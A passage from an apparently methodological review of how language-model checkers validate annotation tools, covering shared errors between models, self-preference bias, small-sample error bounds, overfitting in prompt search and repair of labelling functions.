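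Gemini more likely gave quite different labels the second time. Both runs used a prompt with definitions and examples. The experiment cut the transcripts into stretches of about 80 turns and showed the model each utterance with only the student's previous turn and the tutor's previous turn. Ahtisham and colleagues don't describe the context that Gemini received in the first run, and they don't explain the gap. If Gemini did much worse in the second run than in the first on the same transcripts, self-verification may partly have made up for that drop. That would resemble the writing task, in which self-correction only made up for a poor first prompt.

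Ahtisham and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure could have biased the reference towards the models, but say they have no evidence of this because Gemini did not substantially outperform the other models as an annotator. This reply isn't convincing. A reference that contains 88% of Gemini's labels ought to favour Gemini. The fact that it didn't suggests that the later run differed from the earlier one, but Gemini's readings are still in the reference. After self-verification, Gemini did score higher than GPT-5, at 0.77 to 0.73, although a lead that small could have other causes.

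Those two figures also conflict with the headline result. The paper reports that all three models are above 0.60 after self-verification, so with these two figures the mean would be at least 0.70, not 0.64. The 0.64 is consistent with the paper's overall mean of 0.51 for its nine kinds of verification, so the figures for single models are probably wrong.

The study also has no condition in which a model labels each utterance a second time without being asked to check anything. Such a control would separate the benefit of checking from the benefit of a second attempt, as the fixed message did for the drawings. A second look at the codebook still plausibly improved the labels, because GPT-5 and Claude improved too and neither had helped to make the reference labels. Measuring the size of the gain would require reference labels from people who had worked without any model.

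### Accepting too much

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) report a comparison in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* that looks much worse for the checker. They searched a language model for features that control personality, such as one that makes the model's answers more outgoing or more anxious when turned up, and found 723 candidates. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model, read answers produced at different settings and decided whether each candidate had the intended effect. Three psychologists judged the same candidates independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

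| | Psychologists kept | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model kept | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Model rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the model kept 75% of the features that the psychologists kept. But the psychologists kept only 36% of the features that the model kept. Kappa between the model and the psychologists is 0.31, while the psychologists averaged 0.74 among themselves before any discussion.

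The model was judging candidates that the team had found using pairs of sentences the model wrote. The candidates are not annotators, and the model did not write them. The comparison is best read as a model deciding whether something works as described, which is also the task in a "validate tool" prompt.

The model caught most of the bad candidates, rejecting 69% of those that the psychologists rejected. But bad candidates outnumbered good ones by more than four to one, so the model still accepted more bad candidates than good ones. An accepted tool is therefore less trustworthy when a larger share of the candidates was bad before the check.

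### How many accepted tools are faulty

Suppose a model writes 1,000 annotators and 30% of them are faulty. Its check catches 40% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones.

| | Faulty | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 120 | 35 | 155 |
| Accepted | 180 | 665 | 845 |

Of the 845 accepted tools, 180 are faulty, which is about 21%. In general, if $f$ is the share of faulty tools, $c$ the share of faults that the check catches and $r$ the share of good tools that it wrongly rejects, then

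$$\text{faulty share of accepted tools} = \frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c) + (1-f)(1-r)}$$

The check lowered the share of faulty tools from 30% to 21%. That improvement justifies the few cents the check costs, but a tool that "passed validation" still has about a one-in-five chance of being faulty.

The rates are invented, because published descriptions of such loops rarely include the numbers needed to estimate them, but they are not especially pessimistic. When Qwen checked its own drawings from the code, it rejected 5% of the perfect ones. If between a fifth and a quarter of all the drawings were perfect, it caught between a quarter and a half of the flawed ones. With the rates from the 723 personality features (69% of bad candidates caught and 25% of good ones rejected), 15% of the accepted tools would be faulty.

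A loop like AutoQual's revises rejected tools but doesn't recheck accepted ones, so the 180 faulty tools that passed in the first round stay in the final set. Even if the model repaired all 155 rejected tools perfectly, 180 of the 1,000 would still be faulty, so more rounds can't bring the share of faulty tools below 18%. If each rewrite were only as good as a new draft, 21% of the accepted tools would be faulty in every round.

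A team could instead rerun the check on accepted tools. Whether this helps depends on why the check missed the faults. If the misses were random, and each check has an independent 40% chance of catching a given fault, only about 23 of the 300 faulty tools would pass five checks in a row. However, 23% of the good tools would fail at least one of the five.

If the check catches 40% of the faults because those are the only ones the model can recognize, the same 180 faulty tools pass all five times. Some misses are surely due to chance, since two reviews by the same model can differ, as they did with the CT scans. But if the model misreads a definition, it will approve the labels that follow from that misreading in every round, and the repeated approval will make the tool look better tested than it is.

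## Agreement and accuracy when errors are shared

The case for self-validation rests on the assumption that a model makes different mistakes as a checker than it made as a writer. The more those mistakes differ, the better agreement indicates accuracy.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose an annotator and a checker each label every text yes or no. The annotator is right on a share $a$ of the texts, the checker on a share $c$, and both are right on a share $r$. Then only the annotator is right on $a - r$, only the checker on $c - r$, and both are wrong on the remaining $1 - a - c + r$. With two possible labels, two wrong answers are always the same answer. The two therefore agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

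$$\text{agreement} = r + (1 - a - c + r) = 1 - a - c + 2r$$

Suppose an annotation tool and its checker choose between two labels, and each is 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of texts and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they make exactly the same errors, both are right on 80% of texts and they agree on every text, so the checker never catches an error.

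Inferring accuracy from agreement is harder. If two annotators have the same accuracy $a$, their agreement can be anywhere from $|2a - 1|$ to 1, depending on how much their errors overlap. Agreement of 90% is therefore consistent with any accuracy from 5% to 95%. At 95% accuracy, the annotators are never wrong on the same text, while at 5% they are both wrong on 90% of texts.

Assuming that both do better than guessing only narrows the range to between 50% and 95%. Assuming independent errors as well gives $a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.9$, or an accuracy of 94.7%, but independence is the very thing in doubt. It is better to estimate the share of texts on which both are wrong. If $w$ is that share and $d$ is the share on which they disagree, then

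$$\text{average accuracy} = 1 - \frac{d}{2} - w$$

With 90% agreement, average accuracy is 95% minus $w$, the share of texts that both annotators label wrongly. Someone has to read texts on which the two agree to find $w$, because it can't be calculated from the labels alone. Cohen's kappa doesn't help, since it corrects for how often each annotator says yes but not for shared errors, so two annotators with identical errors have a kappa of 1.

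### Errors that come with the instructions

Following the same rules can lead annotators to make the same errors. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, studied a system that looks for numerical limits in companies' debt contracts, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Four open-weight models read the same selected passages from 15,600 annual filings with the same prompt. Gun then changed one shared rule so that loan agreements attached to a filing counted as well as its main text. The share of filings flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model. Disagreement between pairs of models changed by at most 0.3 points, so a team watching only agreement would hardly have noticed the increase.

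Two stronger models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, then read 420 filings in full. Of the 140 filings that all four original models had marked as containing a limit, 138 did contain one. Of the 220 that all four had marked as containing no limit, 16 contained one. After weighting the results and including 50 further misses found separately, Gun estimates that 5.2% of the unanimous negatives were wrong.

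All 16 misses came from rules that the four models shared. In eight, the prompt hadn't asked for that kind of clause, and in five, the clause lay outside the selected passages. In two, the limit was a formula, which a later rule discarded. All four models found the clause in the last case, but its sentence ran across a page break, so a check on the quoted wording rejected all four records.

The readers were also language models and could share errors. As a check, Gun labelled 40 clauses without seeing the readers' answers. On the 30 that had a settled answer, Gun's label matched it for 24 and was undecided for four. The 5.2% also depends on a broad definition of a limit, and falls to about 1% under a narrow one. Both figures are well above the estimate from a label model fitted to the same outputs, which gave a unanimous negative less than a 0.01% chance of being wrong.

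### Different models, same mistakes

Models also share errors that no common rule explains. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. For 71 models on four-option exam questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. For 349 models on harder questions, mostly with ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong option more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

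Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, with more capable groups of models making more similar mistakes. They compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

On a yes-or-no question two wrong annotators can't choose different wrong answers, so what matters is whether they are wrong on the same texts. Two studies from 2026 measure this with the correlation between models' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. They convert the average correlation $\rho$ among $k$ models into an effective number of independent ones:

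$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses.

| Models | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
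|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 68% | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The last three rows use the same 400 pairs of responses. GPT, Claude and Grok, the most accurate group, all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. On another dataset their accuracy was only 71% but their correlation was still 0.60, so high accuracy doesn't fully explain the correlation. Hossain and colleagues don't identify the cause.

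Two models that are each 92% accurate and make independent errors would agree on about 85% of pairs, and fewer than 1% of the verdicts they agree on would be wrong. With an error correlation of 0.56, their agreement rises to about 94%, but about 5% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong.

### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Some overlap in errors is expected because models tend to get the same hard questions wrong. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used (Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers). When their statistical model allowed questions to differ in difficulty, the excess agreement shrank considerably, and for some pairs of language models it became slightly negative.

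Jo and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that the models get wrong because of a shared blind spot is counted as hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the errors seemed uncorrelated, but a correlation appeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that the leaderboard with mostly commercial models can't show whether the models' errors are correlated.

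Kohli found that the majority vote of nine models was right on 72% of the main dataset, while models with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. The difficulty of the items, measured by how much people disagreed on them, explained between 7% and 14% of that gap.

The choice of measure can also create a correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, where an error is the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 on that measure.

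For a team relying on a checker, the cause of a shared error matters mainly because it affects the remedy. Switching to a different model may help if the cause is a blind spot in the first model, but probably not if the text misleads every reader.

### When every annotator agrees

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) shows shared errors in a labelling study. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 diagnosed why pupils had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs of models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the human reference. The models' majority vote did no better, with a kappa of 0.57 against the human reference.

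All three models tended to make the same error, diagnosing a conceptual gap. In one excerpt, a pupil's answer breaks off in the middle of a division after two correct steps. In the human reference, the diagnosis is withheld, but every model chose a conceptual gap. These shared errors are more worrying than the models' scores against the reference. The scores are less poor than they look, because the team deliberately oversampled difficult categories and its two human coders' agreement was only 0.59 before they discussed their differences.

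*Jawboning the Fed* (2026) reports a similar pattern for news texts, with a kappa of 0.74 among models and 0.50 among human raters. But in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), models agreed with each other less than people did on all six features.

Unanimous labels also vary widely in reliability. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions on which eight candidate answers agreed. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) uses eleven models to check whether a final answer means the same as a reference answer.

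| Who agreed | Task | Share of unanimous labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven models | Comparing an answer with the correct one | 0.9% |
| Four models, all answering no | Limits in debt contracts | 5.2% |
| Nine models | Whether one sentence follows from another | 9.1% |
| Eight candidate answers | Three sets of medical questions | 13.4–22.3% |
| Eight candidate answers | The hardest medical set | 79.0% |

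The eleven models probably did so well because they were shown the correct answer. Voting helped there too, with the majority matching people on 96.0% of cases, compared with 92.5% for the best single model. Annotators could be in a similar position if their codebook settles most cases, but if it leaves them to guess, their task is closer to the medical questions.

The share $w$ can be substantial on yes-or-no questions too. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 such questions about writing systems, so $w$ is at least 5.7% for any two of those models.

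### A model's preference for its own output

A model may also approve its own tool because it favours its own work. This bias, called self-preference, differs from shared error because it depends on whose work the model is judging.

By 2024 several studies had reported that models rate their own output higher than other models' output. Some of these higher ratings may be deserved, however, because a good model's output may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by comparing a model's rating of its own response with a trusted rating of the same response. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for wrong answers from a similarly capable model. If the judge merely finds the question hard, the two rates should be equal.

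The results depend on the task. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models rate selections instead of written text, which removes style as a clue to the author. When the models didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. Labeling a selection as the model's own raised its rating, and labeling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had actually made it.

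*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models merely prefer text that looks familiar to them. It measures self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none. Among the most familiar texts, the ratio was still 1.48 for code but only 1.03 for health answers. For code that a model recognised as its own, it was 1.88. Better output therefore explains some of the raw effect, though how much probably varies by task, and recognition seems to explain some of the rest.

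Shared errors can look like self-preference, because a judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right on 71% of questions and a large Llama model to be right on 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model scored 41%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher ratings, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

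Self-preference is probably a minor problem when a model checks labels, because a bare 0 or 1 contains little that the model could recognise as its own. It could matter more when the model also reads the prompt or code it wrote. Not telling the checker who wrote the tool does no harm, but it won't remove an error that the checker and the tool share.

### Agreement that rises by procedure

A team can also raise agreement by choosing which labels to keep. *Auto-Features*, a corpus of car advertisements, used Gemini 3.6 Flash to screen its human annotators. The model relabelled all 5,440 records in which people had linked a phrase to a list of car features. The plan was to remove only annotators who agreed poorly with both the model and their peers, but few records had two human annotators, and the rule flagged nobody.

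The two annotators who agreed least with the model had kappas of 0.03 and 0.23. Removing them and replacing their 30 records with the model's labels raised agreement between the human labels and the model from 0.687 to 0.693.

Agreement with the model would have risen even if the two people had been right, because the replaced records had matched the model poorly and now matched it exactly. The rise is therefore not evidence of better labels. Agreement between human annotators, which the procedure didn't raise in this way, stayed the same.

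The team also manually reviewed every affected record, which is better evidence, and found that both annotators had misread the task. One example links the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. The replacements were therefore very likely improvements, and errors in only 30 records could do little harm. The same procedure would be riskier with many more records and no review, because it would remove the people who had noticed the model's mistakes. The tutoring study by Ahtisham and colleagues has a similar problem, because its reference labels came partly from a model under test.

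*Auto-Features* also describes a check of 1,445 of Gemini's links by two other companies' models. Claude Fable 5.2 rejected 1.5% of the links and GPT-6 Astra rejected 2.3%. Both models rejected 17 of these links, and the paper reports that all 17 were wrong. The check didn't cover missing links, and it would have missed errors that all three models share.

### Looking for different errors

Using another company's model seems to do little to reduce shared errors. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, error correlations averaged 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93.

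Weaker models make different errors from leading ones, and Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and small open-weight ones. But a weak checker also flags many correct labels as wrong. The table below applies the study's accuracies and correlations to 1,000 yes-or-no texts that an annotator has labelled with 92% accuracy, leaving 80 errors. The annotator and checker are both wrong on a share $(1-a)(1-c) + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)c(1-c)}$ of the texts, where $a$ and $c$ are their accuracies and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors.

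| Checker | Disagreements to read | Annotator's errors among them | Errors left where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% accurate, independent errors | 147 | 74 | 6 |
| 92% accurate, correlation 0.56 | 65 | 32 | 48 |
| 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 348 | 44 | 36 |

The weak checker exposes 12 more errors than the strong one with correlated errors, but it requires reading 283 more texts. Both perform much worse than the independent checker.

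Using a model of a different design may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, and compared one of them, Jev, with three ordinary language models. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive versions of the language models made the same errors. Some of these apparent errors may instead come from faulty human labels or unwritten rating rules, since most of the models rated texts lower than people did.

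Writing several tools with one model is even less promising. Averaging three programs helped ExecJudges only a little, and near-duplicate keyword rules can mislead a label model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model, which makes ten runs equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In Kohli's experiments, rewording the prompt barely changed the effective number, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Pairing a code annotator with a prompt annotator seems more sensible, because a program's errors, such as missing an unlisted phrase, have different causes from a model's, such as misreading a rule.

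Changing what the checker reads may matter more than changing the model. The readers in Gun's study saw whole filings and answered the researcher's actual question, so they could find errors that the passage selection and the original prompt had hidden.

New evidence can lead models to abandon a wrong answer they all agreed on, though they usually keep it. In *Unanimously Wrong*, models reconsidered unanimous answers after reading retrieved counter-evidence. They abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Instructing them to play devil's advocate without any evidence changed none of 746 answers.

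Cases with a known correct label can test a tool without a second opinion. A person who has read the codebook could write "The zip still works after three winters", which must get a 1, and "I expect the zip to last three winters", which must get a 0. Halterman and Keith's elephant test also has known answers, because the added rule determines them. The labels must come from someone other than the model that wrote the tool, and such cases cover only problems somebody has thought of.

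### What disagreement still reveals

If a yes-or-no question has one right answer, two annotators who disagree can't both be right, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. For example, if they differ on 30% of texts, at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more. Agreement doesn't set a maximum error rate, because both annotators can give the same wrong answer.

Disagreement is also a good way to choose which texts to read. In Kohli's study, the majority label was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items and 63.1% of the rest. With the correlated strong checker in the table above, a person would find 32 errors by reading 65 disagreements, while 65 texts chosen at random would contain about five.

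The disputed texts can also show which way a tool errs. Where Gun's four models disagreed, 48 of the 60 filings that were read contained a limit, so the models were missing limits more often than reporting ones that weren't there. But annotators that miss the same things may not disagree, like the three programs that all missed the passage about cold bridging. Reading only the disputed filings would have found none of Gun's 16 unanimous misses. To find such errors and estimate $w$, people also have to read a random sample of the texts on which all the annotators agree.

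## What a small sample can show, and whether revision helps on new texts

When a person labels a random sample of texts, the labels add information that no model in the loop supplied. Even if the labels are correct, the sample is still small, and a team can spoil it by using it for too many things.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose someone labels ten random reviews and finds that the annotator got all ten right. An annotator that is wrong on 26% of all reviews would pass this test about 5% of the time, because $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. At the usual 95% level, ten clean texts therefore rule out only error rates above 26%. With $n$ random texts and no errors, the upper limit $u$ on the error rate is

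$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Random texts, no errors | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

One error in 30 texts, instead of none, raises the upper limit from 9.5% to about 15%. The limits apply only to the collection the texts came from, so a limit based on this year's reviews may not hold for next year's.

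Precision and recall are harder to estimate than accuracy, because each depends on only part of the sample. In the invented table of 100 reviews, the durability rule found four of the ten reviews about long use, a recall of 40%. With only ten such reviews, the 95% interval runs from 12% to 74%. Even a rule that found all ten might miss a quarter of such reviews in the whole collection.

### Rare categories and stratified samples

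A category found in 3% of texts is absent from a random sample of 20 more than half the time ($0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$). A sample needs 99 texts to have a 95% chance of including at least one example, and about 1,000 to include 30 on average.

Stratified sampling can reduce this work. The team divides the collection into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. An obvious way to divide the texts is by the label the tool gave them, 1 or 0. Suppose the durability rule has labelled 10,000 reviews, and a person reads 100 from each group.

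| | Reviews in the collection | Reviews read | About long use, according to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: 1 | 600 | 100 | 67 |
| Rule: 0 | 9,400 | 100 | 6 |

The rule's recall is about 42%, even though it found 67 of the 73 reviews about long use in the sample, or 92%. The sample counts must be weighted because each sampled review that the rule found represents 6 reviews in the collection, while each one it missed represents 94. The rule therefore found about 67 × 6 = 402 reviews about long use in the collection and missed about 6 × 94 = 564.

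Accuracy changes in the other direction, from 80.5% in the raw sample to 92.4% after weighting. In general, if stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ of the collection's $N$ texts and the tool is right on a share $\hat{p}_h$ of the texts read there, then

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat{p}_h$$

The estimate of recall is still rough. Six misses in 100 unflagged reviews are consistent with a true rate between 2.2% and 12.6%, which puts recall anywhere from about 25% to 66%. Most further labels should therefore go to reviews that the rule did not flag.

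*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used a sample of this kind. The team studied how computational linguistics papers describe their human evaluations, and had three language models vote on which papers to include. The models accepted 1,891 papers and rejected another 1,729 that dealt with long generated texts but seemed to contain no human evaluation. The team read 50 of the rejected papers and found a human evaluation in three.

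Scaling up from the sample suggests about 104 missed papers, with a 95% interval from about 22 to 286. The team read 356 of the accepted papers and found that 284 belonged in the study, which suggests that about 1,500 of all the accepted papers did. The recall of this last step is therefore about 94%, though it could be as low as 84%. This figure doesn't count papers that an earlier step had wrongly removed.

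No weighting is needed if every stratum contributes texts in proportion to its size. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of how English speakers use the verb "consider", recommends a final check on a sample drawn this way. The check needs roughly 1,450 labelled lines to measure an accuracy of about 96% to within one percentage point. Dividing the study's material by source would have produced 1,441 strata, so the sample would have contained about one line from each. Such a sample can give a good estimate of overall accuracy, but it can't show which sources the model handles badly.

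### Why choosing the best annotator spoils the sample

Suppose a team scores 20 annotation tools, each exactly 80% accurate, on the same 50 labelled texts and keeps the best. Each score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/50}$, or 5.7 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the highest will average about 90%, so the team will typically overstate the accuracy of the tool it keeps by about 10 percentage points.

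The inflation is smaller when the annotators are similar, because they tend to find the same texts easy. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the best score would average about 0.87. Using more texts also reduces the inflation. With 200 texts and independent scores, the best score would average about 0.85.

Reusing a sample can do more damage when each decision builds on earlier scores. Suppose 21 annotators label 50 yes-or-no texts by flipping coins. A team reverses the labels of any annotator that scores below half, then takes a majority vote of all 21. The vote will match about 70% of the 50 reference labels, compared with about 65% for the best single annotator, but on new texts it will match only half on average. The team can fit the vote to the sample this way using only the 21 scores, without seeing any individual reference label.

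Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, relate this problem to 2015 work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues on how much reusing a held-out sample causes overfitting. Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout", which gives the analyst access to held-out scores only through a program. When the score on the development texts is close to the held-out score, the program returns the development score. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The analyst therefore learns little about the particular held-out texts and can safely query the program many more times.

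The method suits large samples. With 50 texts, a single label changes accuracy by two points, so noise strong enough to hide the effect of one text would also hide most differences between annotators. A small team is better off using its held-out sample only once.

### Two published procedures

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with AI coding agents. They needed labels for questions such as what a user is asking for and whether the user is pushing back against the agent's work. For most questions, two people refined the codebook on 10 items, labelled 90 more independently, and then settled their disagreements, which produced 100 reference labels. They tested 9 to 11 models on these labels, with 2 to 4 wordings of each prompt, and usually chose the model and wording that scored highest.

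Qwen-3.5-27B scored highest on the users' requests, matching 76 of the 100 labels. With their best wordings, the 11 models averaged about 70. If every model had a true accuracy of 70% and their scores varied independently, the highest score would average about 77, so Qwen-3.5-27B may be no better than most of the others. Some differences are probably real, since the weakest model scored only 59.

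Baumann and colleagues measured the reported accuracies on the same 100 items they used to choose the models, so the figures are probably somewhat too high. They do warn readers against taking the labels at face value and recommend further validation. For pushback, they passed over a model that scored 0.74 for a cheaper one that scored 0.67, so luck in the scores influenced that choice less.

Mei and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini and refined its prompts on 26 papers, then tested the result on 125 different papers, 25 from each of five human annotators. The model answered 31 questions about each paper. The team published its results only for the 13 questions on which it was more than 75% accurate in the test.

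This is a much better procedure, but more than half of the questions still failed after the prompts had been refined. The paper doesn't give the scores on the 26 papers, so nobody can calculate how much the scores fell on new papers.

The 75% threshold is also too easy to meet for questions whose answer is nearly always no. The table compares the model's accuracy with the accuracy a tool would get by always answering no, estimated from the 284 papers that people labelled.

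| Does the paper report this? | Model | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 78% | 54% |
| Payment to annotators | 78% | 71% |
| Ethics review | 88% | 89% |
| Filtering of the collected labels | 90% | 94% |
| A power analysis to set the sample size | 100% | 100% |

The 78% for annotator agreement is a good result, but the 90% for filtering is lower than a tool would score by giving every text the same label. Testing on a held-out sample doesn't solve this problem, so precision and recall, or kappa, are needed.

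Using the 125 papers to decide which questions to publish is also a mild form of selection. One question passed with a score of 76%, give or take about seven points. Some of the questions that scored just above the passing mark may have passed by chance.

### Whether a revised prompt does better on new texts

Hu and Tang measured how much prompt search gains when the labelled set is small. Their tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by topic, and solving school maths problems. In each round, a Qwen model was given the current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four new versions. The loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on the selection set. They also scored the prompts on 600 items that the loop never used.

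The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. On TREC, 75% to 100% of first rewrites were improvements. Only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace, and on average they made it worse. A loop that keeps revising therefore relies heavily on its selection set to reject bad rewrites.

A small set of texts is poorly suited to comparing two prompts, because a good revision may raise accuracy by only two or three percentage points. If exactly one of the two prompts is correct on a share $v$ of texts, and their true accuracies are close, the difference measured on $n$ texts has a standard error of about $\sqrt{v/n}$. With $v = 0.1$, that is 7.9 points for 16 texts and 2.0 points for 256.

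In the team's preregistered study, when the selection set had 16 items, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on new items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also led to better prompts on TREC, but not on the maths problems. Stricter rules for accepting a revision did not beat simply keeping whichever prompt scored higher.

The same bias affects established search methods. With 16 validation items, GEPA's validation scores overstated the gain by up to 26 points and MIPROv2's by up to 7. Scoring the first and current prompts on 64 unused items removed the bias on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

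Reusing the same texts may also make a loop too conservative, because once it adopts a prompt that scored well by luck, a better prompt has to beat that inflated score. Hu and Tang saw a pattern consistent with this, but their experiments did not isolate the cause. In one small experiment, they drew a new selection set every round, and the final prompt was no better.

Other studies suggest that revision often helps on new texts, but by less than scores on the tuning texts indicate. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 revised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the tuning texts and 5.2 points on new ones. Of the 12 prompts that improved on the tuning texts, nine also improved on the new texts, and the other three each got one fewer test example right.

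*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) reports a smaller benefit. On texts the search hadn't used, the chosen prompt typically beat the average candidate by 1.7 points.

A small development set can also hide a large difference between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right but scored 8.3 points apart on 120 new examples.

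Revision can also make a prompt much worse. *MAGE* (2026) reports that prompts optimised with GEPA on 30 examples scored 34.0% on the test, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. The test had only 50 questions, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. Any search should therefore keep the unrevised prompt as a candidate until the end.

*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) calculates how much the best of several prompts would gain by chance if none were really better than the original. It measures accuracy on the group of texts where a prompt does worst. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the best of 36 prompts gained 0.019, less than the 0.027 expected from chance alone. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the best gain was 2.7 times the chance figure, which is clear evidence of a real improvement.

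Some of the benefit may come from trying more prompts rather than from the revisions. In one task in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), using validation data to choose among five variants at each step clearly helped, but using it to accept or reject a single variant made no detectable difference.

Results do not always differ between development texts and new ones. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) found that different prompts agreed with one another about as much on 150 held-out hospital notes as on the 150 used to refine the prompts. This does not show that the prompts were accurate, because they could share errors on both sets.

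### Repairing labelling functions

Revision can also follow an explicit procedure instead of a model's suggestions. Li, Gilad and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data*, built RuleCleaner, which repairs a set of labelling functions using a few correct labels. (They are a different team from the one behind DALL.)

RuleCleaner treats every function as a tree of yes-or-no tests that ends in labels. It first decides what each function ought to return for each labelled text, changing as few outputs as possible while meeting three conditions:

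- Enough functions give each text a label instead of abstaining.
- Enough of the labels that each text receives are correct.
- Enough of the labels that each function gives are correct.

The team recommends setting all three thresholds at about 0.7. Finding the smallest set of changes is hard in general, but a standard solver can do it for up to about 150 labelled texts.

RuleCleaner then adds tests to each tree until the function returns the intended outputs. In the paper's example, a function labels any product review containing "star" or "stars" as positive. Four labelled reviews reach that label. Two begin with "five stars" and are positive, and two begin with "one star" and are negative. The program looks for a word that separates them, using a measure called Gini impurity:

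$$I = 1 - \sum_y p_y^2$$

Here $p_y$ is the share of texts with label $y$. The four reviews are half positive and half negative, so their impurity is 0.5. Testing for "rather", which occurs in one of the negative reviews, leaves the other three mixed and lowers the weighted average impurity to 0.33. Testing for "one" separates the reviews perfectly and lowers it to 0. The repaired function labels reviews with both "star" and "one" as negative, a sensible rule that should work on other reviews. With so few examples, though, an irrelevant word can separate the positive and negative reviews just as well.

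The repairs worked on new texts. Accuracy over the whole collection rose on eight of nine datasets, both for functions from an older automatic system and for functions written by a language model. The labelled texts are a tiny part of most of these collections, so the accuracy figures are close to held-out scores.

The team also asked GPT-4 Turbo to repair the functions from the same labelled examples.

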